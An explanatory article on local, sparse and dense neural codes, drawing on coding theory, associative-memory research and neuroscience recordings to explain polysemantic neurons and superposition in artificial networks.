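# Sparse and dense codes in neural networks: what coding theory and neuroscience say about polysemantic neurons

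## Neurons, features and codes: the basic terms

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs from the layer before it and passes the sum through a fixed function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For any input, such as an image or a piece of text, a layer of m neurons produces a list of m numbers. In coding theory, that list is a code word, and the rule that turns inputs into these lists is a code.

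For any code, we can ask how many neurons take part, how much information it carries, how well it survives noise and how a later stage can read it. Neuroscientists asked these questions about brains long before large artificial networks existed. The questions have become pressing for artificial networks because people would like to understand a network by examining it neuron by neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

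### Features and their directions

In a hypothetical language model, a layer of four neurons responds to three properties of a text: whether it is French, whether it mentions a dog, and whether it asks a question. French text raises the first and third neurons by 1, a mention of a dog raises the second by 1, and a question raises the third and fourth by 1. A French statement about a dog then gives the code word (1, 1, 1, 0), and a French question about a dog gives (1, 1, 2, 1).

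A property of the input that the network represents is a feature, and the vector of activity that one feature adds is its feature direction; for French it is (1, 0, 1, 0). With n features, where feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the activity h of the layer is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

The linear representation hypothesis is that real networks behave like this. The features can be complicated functions of the input; only the step from feature values to activity has to be a weighted sum. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) support the hypothesis with arithmetic on word vectors (the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen") and with the many single neurons that have a clear meaning. They are less sure what a feature is. Of three working definitions, they lean towards the one that counts as a feature whatever would have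 its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Nobody can apply that definition directly to a trained network, and a good deal of later disagreement stems from this.

A decoder is any procedure that reads feature values from the activity. One decoder for "French" in the four-neuron layer measures how far the activity points along the French direction, scaled so that a purely French text gives 1. An English question, with code word (0, 0, 1, 1), then gives one half instead of 0, because the directions for French and for questions share the third neuron. This error is called interference. A decoder that reads only the first neuron makes no error, so how much harm overlap does depends on the decoder.

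The full set of feature directions is called a dictionary. Nobody knows a trained network's dictionary in advance, so researchers often estimate it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network trained to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It has one unit, called a latent, for each direction.

### Local, sparse and dense codes

Elhage and colleagues use a small example from the neuroscience literature that illustrates several definitions. A population of neurons, each either active or silent, has to represent four shapes in four colours each, making sixteen items in total.

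A network could represent the sixteen combinations of four shapes and four colours with sixteen neurons, one for "red triangle", one for "red square" and so on. This is a local code, in which one neuron is active for each item. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares it to a computer keyboard without Shift and Control keys, where every key stands for one character. The network could instead use eight neurons, four for the shapes and four for the colours, with each item activating one shape neuron and one colour neuron. It could also number the items in binary on four neurons, which have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. On average half of the four neurons are then active, so the code is dense. Földiák's everyday example is ASCII, the binary encoding of characters inside a computer.

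These codes differ in density, the average fraction of neurons active at one time. Sparse codes have a low density, though local codes have the lowest. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that density effectively has a maximum of one half, because if more than half of the neurons are active on average, one can swap "active" and "silent" everywhere without losing information. They also count a code as local if each item has its own small group of neurons and no neuron serves two items.

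How dense a code is depends on what counts as an item. Each object in a busy scene may activate only a few neurons while the whole scene activates many, so Foldiak and Endres describe the components as sparsely coded and the whole as more densely coded. The same ambiguity arises in a language model, where the item may be one feature or a passage of text that activates dozens of features.

### Counting in bits

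The entropy of a source of messages is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions a listener must ask to learn which message occurred. If the sixteen coloured shapes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the red triangle turns up half the time and the other fifteen shapes are equally likely, the entropy drops to about 2.95 bits, because a listener who first asks whether the shape is the red triangle needs no further questions half the time.

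A channel is whatever carries a message, in this case a layer passing information to the next layer. Its capacity is the most information it can pass on reliably, given its precision and noise. A noiseless neuron that is either active or silent carries at most one bit. Redundancy is the part of the capacity that carries no new information.

| Code for sixteen equally likely items | Neurons | Density | Capacity | Redundancy |
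|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per item | 16 | 1/16 | 16 bits | 12 bits |
| One neuron per shape and per colour | 8 | 1/4 | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| Binary numbering | 4 | 1/2 | 4 bits | 0 bits |

Redundancy can help a decoder detect and correct errors. If one neuron flips in the binary code, the result is always another item's code word, so a decoder cannot detect the error. A flip in the sixteen-neuron code leaves either zero or two neurons active, which doesn't match any item, so a decoder can detect the error but not correct it. A better arrangement uses fewer neurons and can do both. With three copies of each neuron in the binary code, twelve in total, a decoder can correct any single flip by majority vote.

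Neurons in artificial networks take graded values, so the number of bits each can carry depends on precision. If a neuron's activity ranges from −1 to 1 and a decoder can distinguish values in steps of 0.1, the neuron has 21 distinguishable levels, or about 4.4 bits. With unlimited precision and no noise, the number of bits would have no limit, so a layer's width alone does not determine how much information it can carry.

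Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, distinguish seven quantities that researchers discuss as capacity. One that is easily confused with channel capacity is feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ measures the overlap of two directions and the sum includes i itself. It equals 1 for a feature whose direction overlaps with no other. In the four-neuron layer above, the mention of a dog has a feature capacity of 1, while French and the question have 4/5 each. These are facts about angles and lengths, and one cannot convert them into bits without adding assumptions about precision and about how often the features occur.

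### Two meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" can describe the inputs or the neurons. Feature sparsity is a property of the inputs, while density is a property of the neurons. If each of the n features is active with probability p, the feature sparsity is S = 1 − p, and the number k of features active at once is pn on average.

Suppose that there are 1,000 features, each active on one input in a hundred. Then S is 0.99 and about ten features are active at a time. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, one for each feature, about one neuron in a hundred is active. If a layer instead represents the same features with 100 neurons, and every feature direction has a nonzero component on every neuron, almost any input will make almost every neuron nonzero, and roughly half would still be active after a ReLU. The code is now dense, although the features are as sparse as before. A code can also be sparse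 when its features are not. If only two neurons in a layer of 100 ever respond, one to an image's brightness and one to its contrast, the density is 2 percent even though both features are present in every image.

Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as exploiting this gap between how rarely features occur and how often neurons are active. Neuroscientists usually use "sparse coding" to mean that the neurons themselves are sparsely active. In research on artificial networks, the phrase more often refers to a search for rarely active features represented by neurons that are active most of the time.

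Even for neurons, sparseness can be measured in two ways. Population sparseness measures how few neurons respond to one input, and lifetime sparseness measures how few inputs one neuron responds to. If neurons are simply on or off, the averages of the two must be equal, as Foldiak and Endres note, because both are the fraction of active entries in the same table of neurons and inputs. Single neurons can still be far from the average. If one neuron out of four responds to every input and the others never respond, each input activates only a quarter of the population, but the neuron that responds is not selective at all.

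### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron there that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these shared some visual quality, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites the neuron as much as possible. The resulting images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common pattern. Polysemantic neurons make the weights between them hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

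Superposition is one explanation for why polysemantic neurons exist. Features are in superposition when their directions overlap but a decoder can still recover them. They usually overlap because there are more features than neurons. With m neurons, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so if there are n > m features, some directions must overlap and at least one neuron must serve more than one feature.

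The converse fails. Let two features have the values x₁ and x₂, and let each have its own neuron, so that h = (x₁, x₂). Both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees. The feature directions become

w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2,

and the activity becomes

h = ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2).

Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The feature directions are still at right angles, because w₁ · w₂ = (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. Measuring the activity along w₁ therefore gives exactly x₁, and measuring it along w₂ gives exactly x₂, with no interference. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to argue that polysemanticity depends on the coordinates used to describe a layer, whereas overlap between feature directions does not. If the same two neurons also represent a third feature, its direction must overlap with at least one of the others, because no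 direction in a plane is at right angles to both.

The rotation is lossless only if the neurons can take negative values. The first neuron's value falls below zero whenever x₂ exceeds x₁, and a ReLU would set it to zero unless a constant added beforehand kept it positive. A layer with a ReLU therefore has preferred axes, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, and one might expect training to align features with neurons whenever there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

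The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes ways in which neurons can mix features even when a network has room to represent them separately. It reports experiments in which small networks were trained on tasks with a clean solution of one neuron per feature, such as taking the absolute value of each input. Even networks wide enough to solve the task perfectly learned mixed neurons. Some calculations also call for mixing. For example, a network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and its neurons will then respond to both x and y, although the problem has only two dimensions. Whether we call those neurons polysemantic depends on whether we take x and y, or their sum and difference, to be the natural features.

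These are toy cases. The essay does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and its author thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers see. But superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, so finding a polysemantic neuron does not establish that superposition is the cause.

Definitions of superposition also differ a little. Elhage and colleagues use the term to mean that there are more features than dimensions. In their survey, Shi and colleagues use it to mean that features have overlapping directions but can still be read correctly, however many features there are. The French and question features in the four-neuron layer meet the second definition, even though the layer has more neurons than features.

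### How the question took shape

The idea of judging neurons as parts of a code is older than the artificial networks to which researchers now apply it. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) compared the physiology of his day to studying a wing without knowing that birds fly, because physiologists had plenty of facts about sensory relays but no account of what the relays were for. His paper began the line of thought now called efficient coding, the hypothesis that neurons convey as much sensory information as limited resources such as energy allow. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he added that sensory systems are organized to represent stimuli as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible, which is an argument for sparse codes.

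In the 1980s the discussion moved to networks simulated on computers. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations with distributed ones, where a pattern over many units represents each entity and each unit helps represent many entities. This nearly describes a polysemantic neuron, and they presented it as an advantage. The term "distributed" has since caused confusion because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, it can mean either that separate neurons handle shape and colour or that a population represents more items than it has neurons. The sixteen coloured shapes show how different those two arrangements are.

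Polysemantic neurons became a practical problem once people looked inside trained vision networks. According to the essay on polysemanticity, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in such networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and several groups later described neurons that respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues suggested superposition as the reason in 2020, but there was no network with known features in which to check this. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built toy models for this purpose. They trained very small networks on artificial features of known sparsity and showed that, when features are rare enough, the networks store more of them than they have dimensions.

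In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) proposed treating polysemanticity as a property of the whole layer's code rather than a peculiarity of single neurons, so that it can be studied with the tools of information theory and neuroscience. They argue that polysemantic neurons are the default in a layer that encodes information efficiently, which would mean that monosemantic neurons are the ones that need explaining. They classify codes by how inputs correspond to patterns of neuron activity, and they treat superposition as a subtype of polysemantic coding. Their classification does not consider whether the feature directions are at right angles.

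## What local, sparse and dense codes gain and lose

Which of the three codes for the sixteen coloured shapes is best depends on what the rest of the network has to do with the result. Földiák compares local, sparse and dense codes on seven properties:

| Property | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational capacity | very low | high | very high |
| Memory capacity | limited | high | low |
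| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation | none | good | good |
| Interference | none | controlled | strong |
| Fault tolerance | none | high | very high |
| Items held at once | unlimited | several | one |

These are qualitative judgements about typical codes, and some of them hold only under further conditions.

### Counting patterns

Representational capacity is the number of different items that a code can distinguish. A local code on 100 binary neurons has 100 patterns. If each pattern has five active neurons, there are 100!/(5! × 95!) = 75,287,520 patterns, or about 26 bits. With fifty active neurons, there are about 10²⁹ patterns, or about 96 bits. Graded neurons raise the count further. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, note that m neurons with M levels of activity allow Mᵐ patterns.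 With the 21 levels of the earlier example, 100 neurons would have about 10¹³² patterns.

Hardly any of this capacity is useful. Foldiak and Endres estimate that about 40 binary neurons could give each moment in a lifetime its own pattern. That seems more than enough, since 40 neurons have about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) patterns and eighty years contain only 2.5 billion seconds.

The count also shows that a sparse code need not have monosemantic neurons. In the code with five active neurons out of 100, each neuron is active in 5 percent of the patterns, or 3,764,376. Whether the items those patterns represent have anything in common depends on how the code assigns patterns to items, which density does not determine.

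A code that can represent many items is not necessarily easy to read. The simplest way to read a code is a linear readout, in which a single later neuron adds up weighted activity and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. With a local code, we can make this neuron fire for any chosen set of items by giving a weight of 1 to each neuron whose item is in the set and 0 to the rest. A network can learn such weights in one trial with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together.

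With a dense code, the same 100 weights have to sort patterns that all overlap. Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, give an upper limit of two random patterns per neuron at a density of one half, whatever the learning rule. By that limit, a reader of 100 neurons can sort about 200 of the 10²⁹ available patterns in an arbitrary way. Beyond that, the network needs intermediate layers and many training examples, and according to Földiák it usually cannot add a new association without retraining on the old ones. The reader also needs input from the whole population, which Földiák and Endres think a single biological neuron cannot manage for more than a few thousand neurons.

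### What overlap does

Generalisation and interference have the same cause. If a Hebbian rule teaches an output neuron to respond to one pattern, the neuron will also respond to other patterns, in proportion to the number of active neurons that they share with the first. Sometimes we want this response and sometimes we don't. (Földiák's "interference" is between learned associations, not between features that are active at the same time.)

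Two random patterns with 50 of 100 neurons active share 25 active neurons on average, so everything the output neuron learns about one pattern carries over to a typical other pattern at half strength. Two random patterns with only five active neurons share none in 77 percent of cases, and learning about one then does not affect the other. In a local code, nothing carries over. Földiák regards this as a serious defect, because a system that makes fine distinctions will never meet exactly the same situation twice, and without overlap its past experience would be useless.

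Overlap produces sensible generalisation only if similar items have similar patterns. Földiák contrasts a code that gives each item a random set of neurons with one in which each neuron stands for a meaningful aspect of the item. The two codes can have the same density. Földiák and Endres give the example of a scene with a tiger, where running away is the right response whatever the colour of the leaves. If some part of the code stands for the tiger, a network reading the code can attach the response to that part and ignore the rest.

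The local code is the least fault-tolerant because losing one neuron loses one item, but adding a single backup for each neuron greatly reduces the risk. Földiák points out that if a neuron works 99 percent of the time, at least one of two independent copies works 99.99 percent of the time. He rates the fault tolerance of dense codes "very high", assuming that most of the available patterns are unused, as they would be in a brain. The four-neuron code for sixteen items uses every pattern, so it tolerates no faults.

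The last row of the table concerns items that are present together. Földiák describes how, as more items activate their neurons, the active neurons come to include the patterns of absent items, which he calls "ghost" items. With 100 neurons and five items present, a code that gives each item five neurons will typically have about 23 active, and the chance that another item's pattern falls entirely within them is about 1 in 2,200. If each item has fifty neurons, about 97 will be active and the chance is about 1 in 8. With 1,000 items in use, the sparse code produces an average of about one ghost for every two sets of five items, and the dense code produces more than a hundred per set.

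### Why sparse patterns are easier to store

Memory capacity differs from representational capacity. An associative memory is a network that stores patterns in the connections between its neurons. Given a fragment or a distorted copy of a stored pattern, it settles into the complete one. Dense codes can represent the most patterns, but they work poorly in associative memories.

The 1969 model by Willshaw and colleagues shows why. A connection switches on permanently if its two neurons are active together in a stored pattern. During recall, a neuron becomes active if it has switched-on connections from all the active neurons in the cue. If a fraction a of the neurons is active in each pattern, each pattern uses a fraction a² of the connections.

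In a network of 1,000 neurons with a density of one half, each pattern uses a quarter of all connections. After twenty patterns, 99.7 percent of the connections are on, and nearly half of the neurons that should stay silent become active. At a density of one in a hundred, each pattern has ten active neurons and uses one connection in 10,000. It takes about 7,000 patterns to switch on half of the connections, and even then only about one neuron becomes active by mistake. *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks* (Rolls and Treves, 1990) gives the limit for this model as roughly 1/a² patterns, where a is the density.

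They trace the advantage to crosstalk, the part of a neuron's input during recall that comes from the other stored patterns. Firing rates cannot be negative, so two patterns produce no crosstalk under a plain Hebbian rule only if they share no active neurons. This limits a network of neurons with a linear response to 1/a patterns. A threshold filters out small amounts of crosstalk and raises the limit to the order of 1/a².

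The learning rule matters as much as the density. Rolls and Treves find that if the rule subtracts the average activity of the input neurons, linear neurons gain nothing from sparse patterns, because positive and negative contributions to the crosstalk can cancel. With the wrong rule, sparse patterns are worse than dense ones, as in physicist John Hopfield's original model. Its neurons take the values +1 and −1, so two neurons that are silent together count as agreeing, and sparse patterns agree almost everywhere. *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity* gives a bound under which such a network could retrieve at most two patterns if 10 percent of the neurons are active. Subtracting the average activity from each pattern removes the problem.

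Tsodyks and Feigelman analysed a rule of this corrected kind in 1988. As Feng and Brunel state the result, the largest number of patterns that m neurons can store is

P ≈ m / (2a |ln a|)

when a is small. At a density of 0.01 the formula gives about 11 patterns per neuron, while the capacity at a density of one half is only about 0.14. The derivation assumes a very large network in which every neuron connects to every other, random patterns with no correlations, and the best possible firing threshold. It is also exact only in the limit of vanishing density, and real capacities approach this limit very slowly. At a density of 0.01 the rule still stores only about a third of what the best possible connections could.

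Sparse patterns also contain less information. A pattern with half its neurons active holds one bit per neuron, while a pattern with one neuron in a hundred active holds about 0.08 bits per neuron. As density falls, the number of patterns an associative memory can store grows without limit, but the information stored per connection rises only from about 0.14 bits towards 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. Sparse coding therefore lets the memory store perhaps five times as much information, and the rest of the increase in the number of patterns comes from each pattern containing less information.

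Simulations support this reasonably well. Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*, tested seven learning rules on networks of up to 2,304 neurons, where the number of active neurons was the square root of the total. The number of patterns grew with network size as the formula predicts, but with a constant between 0.04 and 0.18 instead of one half. The test was demanding, because a network succeeded only if it recalled 90 percent of its patterns perfectly from distorted cues. Willshaw's rule stored 0.37 bits per connection, close to the theoretical 0.35. Correlated patterns lowered capacity, especially for Willshaw's rule and the plain Hebbian rule, so the formula may overestimate capacity for natural inputs.

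When patterns are much sparser still, with only about log m active neurons, the network can store on the order of m²/(log m)² of them, compared with m/(2 log m) for the standard Hopfield network (Gripon, Heusel and colleagues, 2015, *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories*). Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with large capacities*, extend this to networks whose connections join r neurons at a time instead of two, where the exponent 2 becomes r. Their proofs show that any given stored pattern is very likely to be stable, but not that all patterns are stable together or that the network can repair a damaged cue.

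According to Rolls and Treves, using a group of active neurons for each pattern, rather than just one, lets a network represent more patterns, respond sensibly to similar inputs and keep working after some damage.

These results all concern networks that store memories in their connections using simple rules. A layer in an image classifier mostly passes information on, and its training doesn't use Willshaw's rule. The argument about crosstalk applies to such a layer only to the extent that later neurons read it in a similar way.

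### Four codes for coloured shapes

The table at the start of this section places codes on a single scale of density, from local to dense. In an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, Olah (2023) argues that this scale mixes up two things. He uses four codes that Thorpe drew up in 1989 to illustrate the range between "local" and "distributed". Three of them are the codes for coloured shapes with sixteen, eight and four neurons. The fourth, which Thorpe calls semi-distributed, has one group of neurons for colours and another for shapes, but the items within each group share neurons. For example, neurons A and B together represent green, and neurons D and E together represent square.

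Olah uses "composition" to mean describing an item by independent features that can combine freely, such as colour and shape. Superposition means having more features than neurons.

| Thorpe's name | What the features are | Composition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | colour-shape pairs | no | no |
| Semi-local | colours and shapes | yes | no |
| Semi-distributed | colours and shapes | yes | yes |
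| Highly distributed | colour-shape pairs | no | yes |

The semi-local code represents a red triangle with two neurons, each monosemantic, whereas every neuron in the highly distributed code is polysemantic. Both codes are "distributed", but in different senses, which Elhage and colleagues distinguish.

*Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary in a debate among psychologists, called the terms "local" and "distributed" a poor description of neural codes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds rotation as another way for a representation to be distributed. Olah mentions rotation but sets it aside as trivial. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation.

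### What a linear readout can select

The four codes differ most in what a later neuron can do with them. Suppose a later neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. In the local code, it needs positive weights from two neurons, the one for black circles and the one for white triangles. In the semi-local code, no choice of weights works. The weights for black and circle would have to sum to more than the threshold, as would those for white and triangle, so all four would sum to more than twice the threshold. But black plus triangle and white plus circle must each stay at or below the threshold, so the same four weights can sum to at most twice the threshold.

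There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide the sixteen items into those that should make the later neuron fire and those that should not. A linear readout can produce all of them from the local code, 6,902 from the semi-local code and 1,882 from the four-neuron binary code.

The semi-local code's 6,902 include the ones we are most likely to want. Every colour and every shape has its own neuron, so a reader that has learned to respond to the green neuron will respond to a green triangle even if it was trained only on green squares and green circles. The local code doesn't allow this generalisation, because a reader can pick out red by adding up the four neurons for red items but has to learn each one separately. Researchers train linear readouts, called linear probes, to test whether a layer represents some property. Olah points out that a probe for red would succeed on the local code, although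 he doubts that we should say the code has a red feature.

In the binary code, a linear readout usually cannot select even a single colour. If the items are numbered arbitrarily, the four green ones can have any four of the sixteen patterns, and a linear readout can select only 88 of the 1,820 possible sets of four. Colours become readable if two neurons encode the colour and the other two encode the shape, but this is composition again, with colours in superposition on one pair of neurons and shapes on the other.

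Composition becomes ambiguous when two objects appear together. A red circle and a blue square activate the same neurons as a blue circle and a red square: those for red, blue, circle and square. The local code distinguishes the two pairs because it can represent any set of items. The semi-local code is fairly sparse but still fails with two objects, so the "several" in Földiák's table depends on how the code assigns its patterns.

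### Why composition and superposition compete

Researchers sometimes say that distributed representations can generalise to new combinations and, at the same time, hold more features than there are neurons. Olah objects that the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition, and that both draw on the same supply of activation patterns.

A group of m binary neurons can form 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can be present or absent in any combination, the neurons need a different pattern for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, so n cannot exceed m. If only one feature is ever present at a time, each feature needs just one pattern, so the neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ features. Four neurons can therefore represent four freely combining features or sixteen mutually exclusive ones. Elhage and colleagues write that the densest codes make most sense for items that never occur together.

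Real features are usually in between, because many of them exclude one another and only a few are present at a time. Most combinations therefore never occur, and the code can use their patterns for additional features. If exactly five features are active at a time, counting alone would allow 100 binary neurons to represent about 2.7 million features. With twenty active, the figure drops to about 275. These are upper limits that ignore the harder requirement that a later layer be able to read the features.

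Suppose that, as in Thorpe's semi-distributed code, each colour has its own pair of neurons, and green's pair is A and B. A later neuron with equal weights from A and B, and a threshold that requires both to be active, responds only to green when one colour is present, because every other colour activates at most one of the two. But if red activates A and C, and blue activates B and C, a red object next to a blue one activates both A and B, and the later neuron fires although nothing is green.

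The same conflict appears with graded neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a code that represents three colours with two neurons by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). A decoder can measure the activity along each colour's direction and set negative results to zero. It recovers a single colour exactly, giving 1 for that colour and 0 for the other two. When red and green are both present, it gives 1/2 for each. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so the activity is (0, 0) and the decoder gives 0 for every colour.

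## How dense the codes of brains and trained networks are

The comparison of local, sparse and dense codes assumed that neurons are either active or silent. But neurons in both brains and artificial networks have graded activity, so to measure how dense their codes are, we need either a threshold for counting a neuron as active or a measure that doesn't need one.

### A measure for graded activity

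Neuroscientists often use a measure that Treves and Rolls introduced in 1991. If m neurons respond to an input with activities r₁ to rₘ, the measure is the square of the mean activity divided by the mean of the squared activities:

a = (Σᵢ rᵢ / m)² / (Σᵢ rᵢ² / m).

Suppose one of ten neurons fires at 10 spikes per second and the others are silent. The mean rate is 1 and the mean of the squared rates is 10, so a = 1²/10 = 0.1. If five neurons fire at this rate, a = 5²/50 = 0.5, and if all ten do, a = 10²/100 = 1. When all the active neurons fire at the same rate, a equals the density. Neuroscientists call a the "sparseness", although a low value means a sparse code. Some papers reverse the scale so that 1 is the sparsest value.

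With graded activity, a is harder to interpret. As Rolls notes in *Cortical coding*, it equals 0.5 for an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which low rates are common and higher rates become steadily rarer. So a can be 0.5 even when hardly any neuron is completely silent. Background firing also raises a. If one neuron fires at 50 spikes per second and nine others at 5, a is 0.33. If we first subtract 5 from every rate, it is 0.1.

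The same formula gives lifetime sparseness if the r's are one neuron's responses to different inputs. The average lifetime and population values, which are equal for neurons that are simply on or off, can differ a great deal for graded ones, as in this example with four neurons (rates in spikes per second):

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Lifetime a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
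| Neuron B | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Neuron C | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Neuron D | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Population a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Every neuron is selective, but the population response is never sparse, because all four neurons respond to any given input with the same strength. Swapping the rows and columns gives the opposite case, in which the population response is sparse but no neuron is selective.

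Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) state in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that the two averages agree if neurons respond independently of one another. Real neurons don't, so the averages can differ. Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011) add in *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex* that a code can have high lifetime sparseness however many spikes it uses. Doubling every firing rate leaves *a* unchanged, so a low *a* does not prove that a code saves energy.

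### Recordings from monkeys and humans

The inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, contains neurons that respond mainly to faces. Rolls and Tovee measured the responses of 14 such neurons in macaques to 23 faces and 45 other images. The average lifetime a was 0.65. A neuron that responded to only one image would have had a value of 1/68, or 0.015, and none of the 14 had a value near that. *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli* (Rolls, Treves and colleagues, 1997) reports that one neuron's response carried on average 0.39 bits about which of 20 faces the monkey was looking at. Identifying the face takes 4.3 bits, so the brain has to combine the responses of many neurons.

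The value of 0.65 makes the code look denser than it is. It includes spontaneous firing, and subtracting that lowers the average to 0.33. It also covers only neurons that responded to some of the images, and Rolls estimates that at least ten times as many did not respond to any. Ten silent neurons for each responsive one would divide the population value of a by eleven, bringing 0.33 down to 0.03.

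Rolls also gives values for four other areas of the macaque brain, without subtracting spontaneous firing:

| Area | Stimuli | Lifetime a | Population a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 64 places in a room | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Primary taste cortex | 24 tastes, textures and temperatures | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | the same 24 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Amygdala | the same 24 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The hippocampus helps store memories, so its lower value fits the finding that associative memories can hold more patterns when those patterns are sparse. The comparison is rough because the stimuli differ and some of the tastes and textures resemble one another.

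A much lower figure comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a fluorescent protein to record 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another while the animals viewed 2,250 natural images. They counted a neuron as strongly active if its response exceeded half its highest response to any image. On average, about 0.5 percent of the neurons were strongly active for a given image.

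Much of the difference between 0.65 and 0.5 percent comes from the choice of measure. A neuron whose responses follow an exponential distribution has an a of 0.5. Its highest response to 2,250 images will be about eight times its mean, and it will exceed half of that maximum for only about 1.6 percent of the images. Researchers sometimes confuse the two scales. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* compares its own sparseness values with "0.49 and 0.41" from Tang and colleagues, whose figures were 0.49 and 0.41 percent.

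Tang and colleagues also tested how much the weaker responses contribute. A decoder given all the responses picked the correct image out of 2,250 in 54 percent of cases for one monkey and 38 percent for the other. With only the strongest 0.5 percent of responses, its accuracy fell to 28 and 21 percent. To reach 99 percent of its full accuracy, it needed the strongest 40 percent of responses in the first monkey and 30 percent in the second. The code is therefore extremely sparse if we count only strong responses, but much less sparse if we include the weaker ones that help a decoder.

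The best-known candidates for a local code are in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to hardly any other pictures. A test with about a hundred pictures cannot establish that the neuron represents only her. Suppose a neuron responds to 50 of the 10,000 people, places and objects that someone knows. In a test with 100 of them, it will respond to none in about 61 percent of cases and to exactly one in about 30 percent. Of the neurons that respond to anything in the test, about three in four will therefore seem to respond to only one concept. The Aniston neuron turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared in the same television series.

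For the same reason, we cannot rule out one-concept neurons. Rolls concedes that some of the many neurons that respond to nothing in an experiment might respond to a single stimulus that nobody has tried.

### Do brains maximise sparseness?

Barlow proposed that sensory systems use as few active neurons as possible, which suggests that the brain makes its codes as sparse as it can without losing information. A low density does not by itself support this, because neurons that are selective for any reason will be silent most of the time. Berkes and colleagues also point out that there is no reference value to compare a measured sparseness against. They therefore looked at whether sparseness changes when the theory predicts it should.

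They first trained a sparse coding model on small patches of natural images. The model represents each patch as a sum of learned patterns, few of which are strongly active at a time, and its activity became sparser as it learned. They then analysed V1 recordings from 15 ferrets watching scenes from a film. The ferrets ranged in age from about 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. Population and lifetime sparseness both decreased with age. The neurons also became more dependent on one another, whereas a code that removes redundancy should make them less dependent.

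Their second test used three adult rats under varying levels of anaesthesia. In the model, neurons compete through their connections with each other, and weakening these connections makes activity denser. Anaesthesia seems to disrupt such connections more than it disrupts the input from the eyes, so it should have made the rats' V1 activity denser. Instead, activity was densest when the rats were awake. This argument is less direct than the one from development because it depends on what the anaesthetic does to the circuit. In both experiments, each electrode picked up several cells, which makes the absolute values unreliable but should affect the comparisons less.

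Some evidence also favours sparse coding. In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 in awake macaques and varied how much of a scene was visible around the small region that drives a neuron directly. Showing more of the surroundings made individual neurons more selective, the population response sparser, and pairs of neurons less correlated. These results show that the circuit suppresses some responses that the surroundings make redundant, but not that it maximises sparseness.

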